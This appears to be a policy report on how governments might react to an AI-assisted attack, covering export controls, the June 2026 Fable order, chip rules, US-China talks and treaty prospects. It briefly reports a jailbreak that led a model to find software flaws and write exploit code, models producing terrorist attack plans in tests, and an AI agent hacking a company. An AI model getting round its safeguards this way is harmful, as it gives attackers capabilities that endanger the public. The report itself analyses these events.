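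Controls also concentrate power. If only a few companies may hold the strongest models, everyone else depends on their prices and their judgement about who deserves access. Hopkins lists regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulators, as a risk even in DNA screening. Tracking chips, monitoring training and interviewing researchers under an agreement would give governments new means of surveillance. Scher and colleagues accept that officials could abuse them, but argue that the present course is worse because superintelligence could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. This argument assumes that superintelligence is coming, so it does not justify the controls to someone who worries only about terrorists.

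A ban on publishing model weights would harm poorer states in a different way. They have few advanced chips and no leading AI companies, so many of their universities and firms rely on open-weight models that they can adapt and run themselves. The ban would make them customers of American or Chinese companies, which could raise prices or cut them off. Under the institute's draft, countries outside the council could gain access to computing facilities for permitted uses, but two governments would at first decide which uses to permit.

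DNA screening would be cheaper for these countries to accept, but a small supplier must still pay for software, updates and staff to investigate suspicious orders. If it can't, its customers may have to buy abroad. The Hindustan Times article proposes that India provide the updates and checks to laboratories across the poorer countries as an affordable service, as it has done with digital identity and payments.

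## What could governments do at home within weeks of an attack?

A law on DNA screening or a register of AI chips takes months or years to set up. In the first weeks after an attack, ministers would use powers they already had, few of them written with AI in mind. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used such powers to issue an order that took two AI models offline worldwide for more than two weeks, although no attack had happened.

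### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable went to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos, which had fewer, went to a small group of organisations working on cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to point out flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

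On the evening of Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the danger. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

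The Commerce Department had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a single company that it needs an export licence, effective immediately. It had sent such letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this letter as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

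The order's legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce cited a regulation about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, yet applied the order to all foreigners. Fable's users also never receive its weights, and Commerce had long treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) found the legal framework plausible but objected that the government had acted without standards and on disputed facts. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June.

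Commerce withdrew the order on 30 June, after 18 days, and users regained access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic maintained that several weaker models, including one from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same flaws. It had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but if it was right, the order took a product off the market while the capability remained available elsewhere.

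A government does not always need a formal order to restrict access to an AI model. Washington asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

After a biological attack, the Commerce Department would have a stronger case. The export control statute lets it require a licence for activities that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction, according to Just Security, an American legal site. Judges would probably hesitate to overrule the government while people were dying. But the export regulations exempt software that is already widely available, so they would do little to restrict a model that anyone can download.

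### Emergency and production powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president declare a national emergency and block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The threat must come entirely or substantially from abroad, so the act is easier to use against a foreign AI model than an American one. In June 2024, the Commerce Department used rules based on this act to ban sales of antivirus software made by the Russian company Kaspersky. The department could ban a Chinese chatbot in much the same way.

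Model weights would be harder to ban, because the act does not let the president restrict "informational materials" such as books and films. Legion Legaltech argued that Fable falls under this exception. Chinese developers still worry that Washington will restrict their open-weight models, a source at one laboratory told Nikkei Asia (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

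The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president collect information about industry and make companies put government orders first. Most of its powers expire unless Congress renews them. In 2023 President Biden used it to make developers report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and the results of their safety tests, a requirement that President Trump revoked in January 2025. After an attack, a president could probably restore the reporting requirement within weeks, or direct factories to make vaccines and protective equipment. The act is a poor tool for banning a model, since its main purpose is to get companies to produce things.

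### Europe, Britain and China

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The strictest duties apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", including open-weight models. The act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

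These powers may be too slow to help in the first weeks. The Commission must normally let a company respond before fining it, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In the railway-station case, the Commission could act against the foreign company that published the model, but it might struggle to collect a fine from a firm with no assets in Europe.

National authorities have moved faster. Italy's privacy regulator took ChatGPT offline there for about four weeks in the spring of 2023 under ordinary data protection law. In January 2025 it ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download the weights of DeepSeek's models. France blocked TikTok in New Caledonia during riots in May 2024. Its highest administrative court ruled the ban unlawful almost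 a year later, long after the riots had ended.

Britain has no law on frontier models, and its AI Security Institute tests them by agreement with the companies. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can issue emergency regulations after a terrorist attack, but these lapse after seven days unless parliament approves them, and after 30 days even if it does. Ministers did not use this power even during the COVID-19 pandemic.

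China would need the fewest new powers. Its internet companies must already verify users' real identities, and rules from 2023 require providers of public AI services to act against users who break the law, to keep records and to report them. Regulators can also suspend a service. But these rules govern services offered to the public in China and do much less to regulate model weights that a Chinese company publishes for the rest of the world.

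### Six measures and their costs

The railway-station group had its own copy of the model, so none of the six measures below would have stopped it. The measures might catch a less careful group, since several known attackers used ordinary chatbots. The first could take effect within hours, and the last might take years.

**Police access to chat records.** American law already lets companies hand over messages voluntarily when someone's life is in danger, and a judge can issue a warrant within a day. In the EU, rules that took effect in August 2026 let prosecutors require a provider in another member state to hand over electronic evidence within eight hours in an emergency, though the rules may not cover every chatbot. Police can obtain only what a company has kept, so a government would probably also want a law on keeping records. Anthropic already keeps Fable conversations for 30 days to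 investigate jailbreaks, and says that this has done it some harm with customers. The loss of privacy would be much greater if police could request records on everyone who had asked about a certain disease, since most of those people would be students, nurses or worried patients.

Governments could order a company to **withdraw a model**. The June order showed that a company can do this within hours if it keeps the weights on its own servers, but businesses that had built Fable into their products lost it without warning. Rozenshtein points out that export controls on the weights would shut out a developer's foreign staff, perhaps including the people needed to fix the problem. Congress may eventually provide a clearer legal basis. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that two members of the House introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" in July 2026, within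 days of the news that an OpenAI agent had hacked a technology company. Amodei has said that governments should be able to block models that independent testers find too dangerous, provided the law guards against political favouritism.

Governments could require AI companies to report dangerous requests. Companies could start within days, because their filters already flag such requests, but a legal duty would probably take months. The result might resemble bank reporting, where American banks can be punished for failing to report a suspicious transaction and financial firms now file more than four million reports a year. An AI company facing similar penalties would report almost any detailed question about a pathogen. Microbiologists would be affected most, and some would stop using the models or switch to one that nobody monitors.

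Governments could require AI companies to check their users' identities. A company could ask for a passport or a payment card within weeks. Checking everyone who uses a model through another company's software would take longer, because a business may have foreign employees and contractors whose requests reach the model through automated tools. Checks would also end anonymous use, which matters to dissidents, and create new stores of identity documents for criminals to steal.

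To ban the publication of certain model weights, a European government could ask the European Commission to act, but the United States would probably need a new law. The only entry for model weights on the US export control list applied to unpublished weights, and the Commerce Department formally removed it in November 2026. American appeals courts have also treated source code as constitutionally protected speech, although the Supreme Court has not decided whether this protection extends to weights.

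Even an immediate order to take down a model may come too late. In May 2013, the State Department told the company Defense Distributed to take down designs for a 3D-printed pistol that it had published days earlier, but people had already downloaded the files about 100,000 times. A publication ban would also make developers of harmless models wary of publishing, leaving fewer models for safety researchers, who often need to open up and alter a model to study it.

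A government can classify its own AI test results immediately. In the United States, the ordinary classification rules cover only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so classifying private AI research would need a new statute or a contract. Scientists also disagree about secrecy. In December 2011 an American advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details of two experiments that had made bird flu spread between ferrets. Three months later the board approved revised versions, and both papers were published in full. Researchers had argued that others needed the details to recognise dangerous strains in nature. Classifying AI research would create the same problem for foreign scientists, vaccine makers and companies that screen DNA orders.

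### The November 2026 chip rule

National rules can also reach companies abroad. Chinese firms cannot legally buy the best American chips, but many rent them in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. Such rentals could account for a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026, according to an estimate that Singh cites. On 16 November the Commerce Department released a rule to stop these rentals, though WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) dates the rule to 15 November.

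Under the rule described in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies that are based in China or certain other countries, such as Russia and Iran, or whose parent is based there. The limit is roughly the power of 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres already serving such customers above the limit had 90 days from the rule's effective date to get a licence. They must also find out who owns their customers, because a supplier has to treat missing information as a warning sign.

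The department also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that report their shipments. The rule was issued as "interim final", so it could take effect on publication, scheduled for 19 November, and the public could comment afterwards.

The rule came days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over his ties to a Chinese executive whose former company was suspected of diverting chips to China. But officials had been working on it since at least August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access*. As with the anthrax laws, a draft was ready when a scandal made the rule urgent. The legal authority is again uncertain because a bill to extend export controls to remote access passed the House in January but has not become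 law.

The rule would hardly affect a terrorist group. Eight chips can run a large model, but they have about a hundredth of the computing power at which the rule applies. The rule also covers only customers that are companies linked to one of the listed countries.

### Control abroad without a treaty

The November rule shows how a national measure can spread abroad. A Malaysian data centre that wants American chips must check who owns its customers, although Malaysia has signed no treaty requiring this. The US Commerce Department can restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, or put companies on a trade blacklist. This pressure resembles the FATF's in banking, but a single government applies it. Shortly before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

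Governments could also act through cloud services. American companies supply more than half of the world's rented computing power, so an American order requiring them to check their customers would apply in many countries. The June order went further, cutting off access to Fable overnight in countries that had never discussed it. But an attacker could turn to a local provider or a Chinese model.

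The EU influences AI developers mainly through access to its market. A developer may find it easier to meet European standards everywhere than to build two versions of a model, but it can also keep the model out of the EU. Meta's 2025 licence for its Llama 4 models denied people and companies based in the EU the right to use them. They could still find the files online, so the restriction affected law-abiding firms more than anyone planning an attack.

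National measures of this kind work best against companies that need American chips or European customers, but they also provoke other powers. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry said on 17 November that Washington was stretching the idea of national security too far and that China would take "necessary measures", according to Voice of America's *США обмежили віддалений доступ Росії та Китаю до передових чипів для суперінтелекту*. China could retaliate by restricting rare earths, metals that chipmakers and many other manufacturers need. In October 2025 it announced controls on them that also covered some goods made abroad, then suspended the controls for a year after a deal with Trump.

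Acting alone can make a treaty less appealing to the attacked country. If the United States can make foreign data centres check their customers without accepting limits on its own models, it has less reason to offer them in return for those countries' consent. A country without that power, such as the one where the railway station stood, would have more reason to want a treaty but less to bargain with.

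## Would the major powers accept binding rules?

The country that was attacked might want a treaty, but the United States, China and Russia would largely decide whether it got one. Each can veto a Security Council resolution. American and Chinese companies also build most of the strongest AI models, so a treaty that left out either country would miss much of what it was meant to control.

### What the three powers have in common

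All three governments face terrorist threats, and they voted together for Resolution 1373, Resolution 1540 and the 2014 ban on travelling abroad to join terrorist groups. A duty to legislate on AI would require more laws of the same kind without restricting their own AI programmes. Since no government knows where a group will strike, each would gain something from the others' policing.

Russia has a long record of proposing such treaties. It proposed the conventions on nuclear terrorism and cybercrime, and in March 2016 it suggested a treaty against chemical terrorism, which it soon extended to cover biological weapons. It took the proposal to the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva that works by consensus and has not produced a treaty since 1996. The United States and several allies doubted the need for another treaty, given the existing conventions and Resolution 1540,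 and negotiations never began.

That failure is probably the best guide to how a treaty on AI-assisted terrorism would fare without an attack. Russia asked other governments to give up almost nothing they wanted to keep, but the need seemed slight and the proposal came from a rival. After an attack, the need would no longer seem slight, but the rivalry would remain.

China and the United States have addressed the danger in vaguer terms. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China called on governments to stop terrorists from misusing AI. A Chinese safety framework of September 2025 lists the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons among AI's risks. That month, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system. He gave no details, and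 in 2001 the United States had rejected the only complete verification text.

Rivals can cooperate against terrorists without much trust. In December 2017, President Putin thanked President Trump for American intelligence that had helped stop an attack in St Petersburg. But in March 2024, the US embassy in Moscow warned that extremists might attack concerts there, and Putin dismissed such warnings as blackmail. Three days after he did so, gunmen killed about 145 people at a concert hall outside the city. Although Islamic State claimed the attack, Russian officials suggested that Ukraine was involved. If attackers used a rival country's AI model, a government would find it even easier to blame the rival.

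### What divides them

The most obvious obstacle is the race for the best models. Trump wrote on social media in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*. The American think tank expected little from that month's summit with President Xi Jinping, because the two countries had different priorities, politics and business models.

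China has a further reason to refuse a limit, because it is behind and a cap on the size of models might keep it there. Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing, thinks Washington wants the two countries to manage AI's risks together while the United States keeps its lead, according to *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper. The article also includes the argument that three-way nuclear arms talks would be unfair while China's arsenal is so much smaller than the American and Russian ones. Beijing could make the same argument about limits on data centres.

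A duty to legislate would avoid this objection only if it were limited to criminal law. The United States and China both treat open-weight models as part of their national strategy. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the US government described such models as having geostrategic value and promised to encourage them, and Chinese companies have won users around the world by releasing their weights for free. Neither government would lose anything by making it a crime to ask a model for help with a weapon, but a duty to stop companies from publishing certain models would require both to give up something they value.

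Governments also fear that other states would use controls aimed at terrorists against them. The US Commerce Department released its rule on renting chips abroad three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. If Washington proposed an international chip register to catch terrorists, the register would also reveal to American officials where Chinese companies were getting chips that the US is trying to deny them. China had a similar worry in 2004, when it would not accept Resolution 1540 until the sponsors removed the word "interdict". American officials also feared exposure in 2001, when they told the negotiators that visiting inspectors would learn their country's secrets.

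### The September agreement

Washington and Beijing began talking about AI risks well before any attack. AI guardrails were on the agenda when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, although The Next Web saw his remarks afterwards as more a procedural signal than a policy announcement. In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York, and American officials proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. China's Commerce Ministry called the talks the first AI dialogue held within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

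Xi visited Washington later that month. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. According to China's account of the meeting, they could also "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI".

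Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that none of these arrangements includes enforcement or verification. She calls them confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that help rivals understand each other and avoid accidental escalation. The passages she quotes from the two governments' accounts mention neither biological weapons nor non-state actors, though "misuse" could cover a terrorist's use of a model. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, also note that the summit ended "without a formal AI agreement".

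In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the two countries were setting up a direct channel to warn each other promptly of serious AI incidents, according to the Russian news agency Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026). He also expected them to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command", as quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Press accounts of the speech do not mention terrorists. The Straits Times article, by the news agency AFP, lists help with building bioweapons among the risks both countries share, but this is the reporter's summary, not a government statement.

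### What Shenzhen produced

Trump met Xi on 19 November while in Shenzhen for a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Xi told him the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese government reported that both sides had promised more cooperation on AI and drug control, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

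Trump and Xi then met Putin, and the three leaders issued a joint declaration. The full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points and does not mention AI, biological weapons or terrorists. The leaders called for UN reform, more refined fuel and limits on international courts, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, concluded that they agree on little except that "none of them should answer to anyone". Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons fits his reading, because it would restrain other countries but not these three, which already have them. A duty to legislate against terrorists would appeal to them for the same reason.

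The two statements that sounded most like commitments on AI came after Trump had gone home, and neither appeared in a joint text. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included this. Also on 20 November, Trump said that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails", without explaining what these would cover or when they would be ready.

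KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) called Trump's promise of guardrails a new move, since he had insisted that regulation would hold back American companies and help China. He made the promise while under pressure over growing technology failures at home, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. Incidents less serious than a massacre may therefore already be shifting his position, but so far he has only promised to talk. VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

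China and the United States set the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Everything they announced between September and November counts as informal coordination, a 3 on the five-part scale.

The incident channel could still help after an attack. If the railway-station group had downloaded a Chinese model, Beijing could use the channel to tell Washington what its developer knew before either side accused the other in public. Whether officials would use it that way depends on what counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor who spoke to AFP, asked whether the term would cover a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would answer at each end.

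### At the United Nations

No government appears to have formally proposed a binding text on AI and terrorism, in the Security Council or elsewhere. The Council's work on terrorists' use of new technology has stayed voluntary. In the Delhi Declaration of October 2022, its Counter-Terrorism Committee said it would draft non-binding principles. Press accounts of the debate of 24 November 2026 mention no draft resolution. The Secretary-General requested a binding instrument on autonomous weapons at that debate, but it would apply to armies rather than terrorists.

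Washington and Beijing disagree about whether the UN should have much of a role. On 28 September, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry said that China attached importance to the UN's central role and wanted a fair system of global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ* (2026). He added that China was willing to keep talking directly with the United States. The year before, China had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai.

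The US government has opposed even mild steps at the UN. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to approve the 40 members of a scientific panel on AI, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. The American delegate called the panel an overreach, although it can only publish assessments.

Washington would not necessarily block every Council text. Resolutions 1373 and 1540 both began as American proposals, and American governments have often used the Council to bind other states to rules the United States already followed. An attack on American soil might lead the same administration to sponsor a narrow resolution against terrorists who use AI. China's support for the UN has limits too, because it can veto any Council decision.

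### Autonomous weapons

Negotiations over weapons that choose their own targets are a test of whether the major powers would accept a capability limit on AI. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the head of the International Committee of the Red Cross asked states to conclude a treaty on these weapons by 2026. Governments had already discussed them for nine years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty restricting arms such as booby traps and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new protocol.

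Most states in the General Assembly, where a majority is enough, want to go further. In November 2025, one of its committees voted 156 to 5 for a resolution urging progress towards rules. The United States and Russia both voted against it, although the United States had supported a similar resolution a year earlier. Assembly resolutions are not binding, and a treaty without these two countries would not cover two of the armies most likely to use the weapons.

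The convention's review conference, held every five years, was due to end on 20 November 2026. Four days later the Secretary-General was still calling for a binding instrument, so the conference evidently had not adopted one.

India's position shows that a government's support for a rule depends heavily on whom the rule would restrain. India raised terrorists' misuse of AI at the November debate, and it has sought a general treaty against terrorism since 1996. Yet in 2023 it voted against the General Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons. Governments that refuse to limit their armies may still accept a duty to prosecute terrorists.

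### States without the strongest models

Developing countries complain instead that rules against misuse can keep useful technology from them. In December 2021, the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on access to technology for peaceful purposes by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions, a close vote by its standards. Supporters wanted fewer export restrictions on developing countries, and most Western states opposed it. By contrast, in 2024 the Assembly adopted without a vote a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build their AI capabilities, which did not require any state to give up export controls.

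Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states that gave up nuclear weapons were promised access to peaceful nuclear technology, and many later complained that the richer states had not kept that promise. Developing countries would probably ask for something similar before accepting AI controls, such as computing time or use of the strongest models on fair terms. China has been more willing than the United States to offer this in UN debates. Trump said on 20 November that he would not let American companies build data centres abroad, which would leave the United States with less to offer.

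A smaller group of states could also make rules without waiting for the major powers. The Council of Europe did so in 2024 with a binding convention on AI, human rights and democracy, which countries outside Europe can join. But countries that join need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence. The major powers have not reliably joined voluntary agreements either. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a set of voluntary principles, and the United States and China were not among them.

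Coalition members also disagree about controls. Any group that wanted to limit chips would need the Netherlands, because of ASML's chipmaking machines. In 2026 the Dutch foreign minister joined China in a statement supporting international governance of military AI and a role for the UN. He also rejected an American bill that would tighten restrictions on selling chipmaking equipment to China, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي* (2026). A coalition without the United States or China could still set standards for companies that want to sell to its members, but it could not stop an American or Chinese company from publishing a model.

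### What specialists expect

Few specialists expect a treaty soon. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told AFP that a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He thinks Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead lets him approve talks. If so, China's progress could make Washington less willing to talk, even though the two countries would have more to discuss. Chan was discussing arms control, so his forecast is much less relevant to a rule requiring countries to prosecute terrorists.

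Chinese government advisers are also wary of limits on development, but some support other binding rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* and similar appeals, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower progress. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, replied that development comes first. Gong Ke, head of a Chinese institute for AI strategy, suggested treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and compulsory incident reporting, according to the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. The speakers also favoured working with the United States on safety.

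Gong was talking about safety in general, but governments also agreed on a binding input control in aviation after the Lockerbie bombing. Aviation rules have never required a country to build fewer or slower aircraft, though they are backed by the threat of lost landing rights. China and the United States would first have to agree on a comparable penalty for AI companies, and each would expect the other to use it against its own companies.

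## What would an AI-assisted attack probably lead to?

Governments would respond differently to a cyberattack on hospitals and to an epidemic, even if both attackers had used the same AI model. The response would probably depend most on the toll and how far the harm spread, how clearly investigators could show that AI had helped, which country the model came from, and whether diplomats already had a draft text. The table lists these conditions for four imagined attacks. The tolls are assumptions, each large enough to dominate the news for weeks.

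| Attack | Toll and spread | Proof that AI helped | Model | Draft text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American attacker releases a non-contagious agent in a US city | 150 deaths, one country | Strong: the company kept the conversations | American, on the company's servers | Bills in Congress, no treaty |
| The railway-station attack, moved to a US city | 400 deaths, one country | Disputed: one laptop, no company records | Chinese, open-weight | None on publishing weights |
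| Deliberate release of a contagious disease | 50,000 deaths, 60 countries | Weak for months | Unknown at first | Texts on disease and biological weapons, little on AI |
| Cyberattack on hospitals and power supply | Hundreds of deaths, mostly estimated | Strong for AI, weak for individual deaths | Several | UN cybercrime convention, few ratifications |

### An American attacker with an American model

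In the first month, the government would use powers it already has. The Commerce Department could try to take the model offline, as it did with Fable 5 in June 2026, but the company would probably withdraw it first. Police could use the company's records to show what the model had told the attacker. The public would then turn its anger on the company and ask whether its staff had missed a warning.

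Canada has been through a smaller version of this since the Tumbler Ridge shooting in February 2026. In June the government introduced Bill C-34, which would create a digital regulator, make chatbot companies reduce the risk of harmful conversations, and ban social media for children under 16, though the ban has little to do with the shooting. Officials said the bill could take a year to pass and the regulator another 18 months to set up, according to CNA's *Canada's move to rein in AI chatbots*, so the rules might start in late 2028.

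Canadians also disagree about what the case shows. British Columbia's attorney general wants to change the Criminal Code to hold AI companies accountable, while the federal justice minister's office says the existing law already applies to them, according to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026). The province has sued OpenAI. *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* (Bruno, 2026) supports the bill but warns against assuming that the chatbot caused the attack or that calling the police would have prevented it. OpenAI says it would report the same account under its new rules.

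The United States would probably move faster after 150 deaths, partly because Congress already has bills on DNA screening. Within a year it might pass one and also require AI companies to report dangerous users. Within five years these rules would probably be permanent, and foreign companies that sell to Americans would follow some of them. A treaty would be unlikely, because the attacker, the victims and the company would all be American, and Washington would need little from other governments.

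### A Chinese model on an American laptop

If the railway-station attackers had used a Chinese model, Washington could blame a foreign company, and could ban its services and sanction its managers within a month. Beijing would probably reply that anyone could have downloaded the same model. The new voluntary channel for AI incidents would get its first serious test.

Investigators would find the model on the attacker's laptop, but that might not prove much. *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute in The Hague, identifies at least eleven plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. Once most plotters use chatbots, finding one on a suspect's computer will be about as informative as finding a search engine. Beijing could also point to American models. In November 2026 the US Government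 Accountability Office reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators asked, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*.

Within a year, the United States would probably restrict Chinese models at home and press its allies to do the same. Congress would have to decide whether to stop American companies from publishing weights too, or to encourage them to publish so that users abroad switched from Chinese models. In the Security Council, the United States and China might still agree to make it a crime to seek AI help with a biological weapon, but they would be much less likely to agree on what companies may publish. After five years, the most likely result is that each country has its own rules, with perhaps a narrow resolution covering both countries.

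China might act differently if the attack happened in Shanghai, because it would then have a strong reason to require its own companies to get licenses to release models, and it could do so by decree. American and Chinese rules could then become similar without any agreement between the two countries.

A weaker country would have fewer options. A year after the bombing near Delhi's Red Fort, India raised terrorists' misuse of AI in a Security Council debate that produced no decision. In Nigeria, according to Homeland Security Newswire, 27 former members of Boko Haram said in interviews that the group had used leading AI models to make its bombs more lethal and plan new tactics. No government seems to have proposed a binding rule in response.

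### A disease that crosses borders

In the first month of an epidemic caused by an AI-assisted attack, dozens of governments would use emergency powers, and probably none would be thinking about AI. Doctors would at first assume the outbreak was natural. Even if police later caught the culprits, they might struggle to show that the attack would have failed without an AI model.

*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, gives several reasons why a company's records might not show what part AI played in an attack. Companies may quickly delete conversations unless their filters flagged them as dangerous, and a filter that failed to stop an attacker may also have failed to flag him. The company might prefer to hide what it found. A careful attacker could also split his questions across several accounts, or use a model that nobody monitors.

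Proof might therefore arrive a year later, when scientists were already using AI to develop vaccines. The essay predicts that many people would conclude that the world needs more AI for defence. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues against building superintelligence, describes a scenario in which AI companies cite a bioweapon attack to argue that they must be allowed to build a better pandemic-defence model quickly. Some companies would surely say this, but the same companies have asked Congress for mandatory DNA screening, and governments could grant both requests.

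The epidemic still has the best chance of leading to a binding agreement. People would have died in many countries, including some of the most powerful, and diplomats could build on existing texts on outbreaks, laboratories and biological weapons. The talks would probably take years, as they did for the Pandemic Agreement, and a dispute over the pathogen's origin could slow them, as the quarrel over the origin of COVID-19 showed. After five years, states might have adopted an agreement on laboratories and DNA suppliers that had not yet taken effect. Whether it included a chapter on AI models would depend on how good the evidence was.

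### A cyberattack that kills

Investigators of a cyberattack could easily show that the attackers had used AI. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* calls such a finding nearly certain for the next attack on critical infrastructure, because capable tools are already widespread. For the same reason, the finding would surprise few people. A cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, and when the essay appeared, nobody had confirmed whether AI was involved.

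Hospital deaths would appear mainly in statistics, months later. A power failure lasting days in winter would be much more visible. The essay compares the Colonial Pipeline attack, which caused queues at petrol stations, with a 2015 attack that cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours. The Ukrainian attack was technically more sophisticated, but it made little lasting impression outside the security profession.

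Within a month, regulators would issue orders to power companies, and perhaps to hospitals. Within a year, parliaments would probably make security standards compulsory and pay for better defences, many of them AI tools. Within five years, the UN cybercrime convention might have the 40 ratifications it needs to take effect, and politicians would credit the attack. But the convention is about prosecuting hackers, not regulating AI models, and its text was finished before the attack, so the attack would only have changed when it took effect. If the attackers worked from Russia or China, the dispute between governments could push AI models off the agenda altogether.

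### A rough estimate

By the strict count, one of the 15 attacks in the comparison table (7%) led to a new binding input control or capability limit worldwide. By the lenient count, four (27%) led to some new binding worldwide instrument. These percentages are poor estimates of the probability because there are so few cases. For example, none of the attacks led to a verified capability limit, but that doesn't mean the chance is exactly zero.

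The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a correction. If something has happened *k* times in *n* cases, his rule puts the chance that it happens next time at (*k*+1)/(*n*+2). The rule follows from assuming that every rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely before anyone looked at the cases.

| What counts as success | Successes in 15 | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Binding capability limit with verification | 0 | 1/17, about 6% |
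| Binding input control or capability limit, worldwide | 1 | 2/17, about 12% |
| The same, counting EU rules | 2 | 3/17, about 18% |
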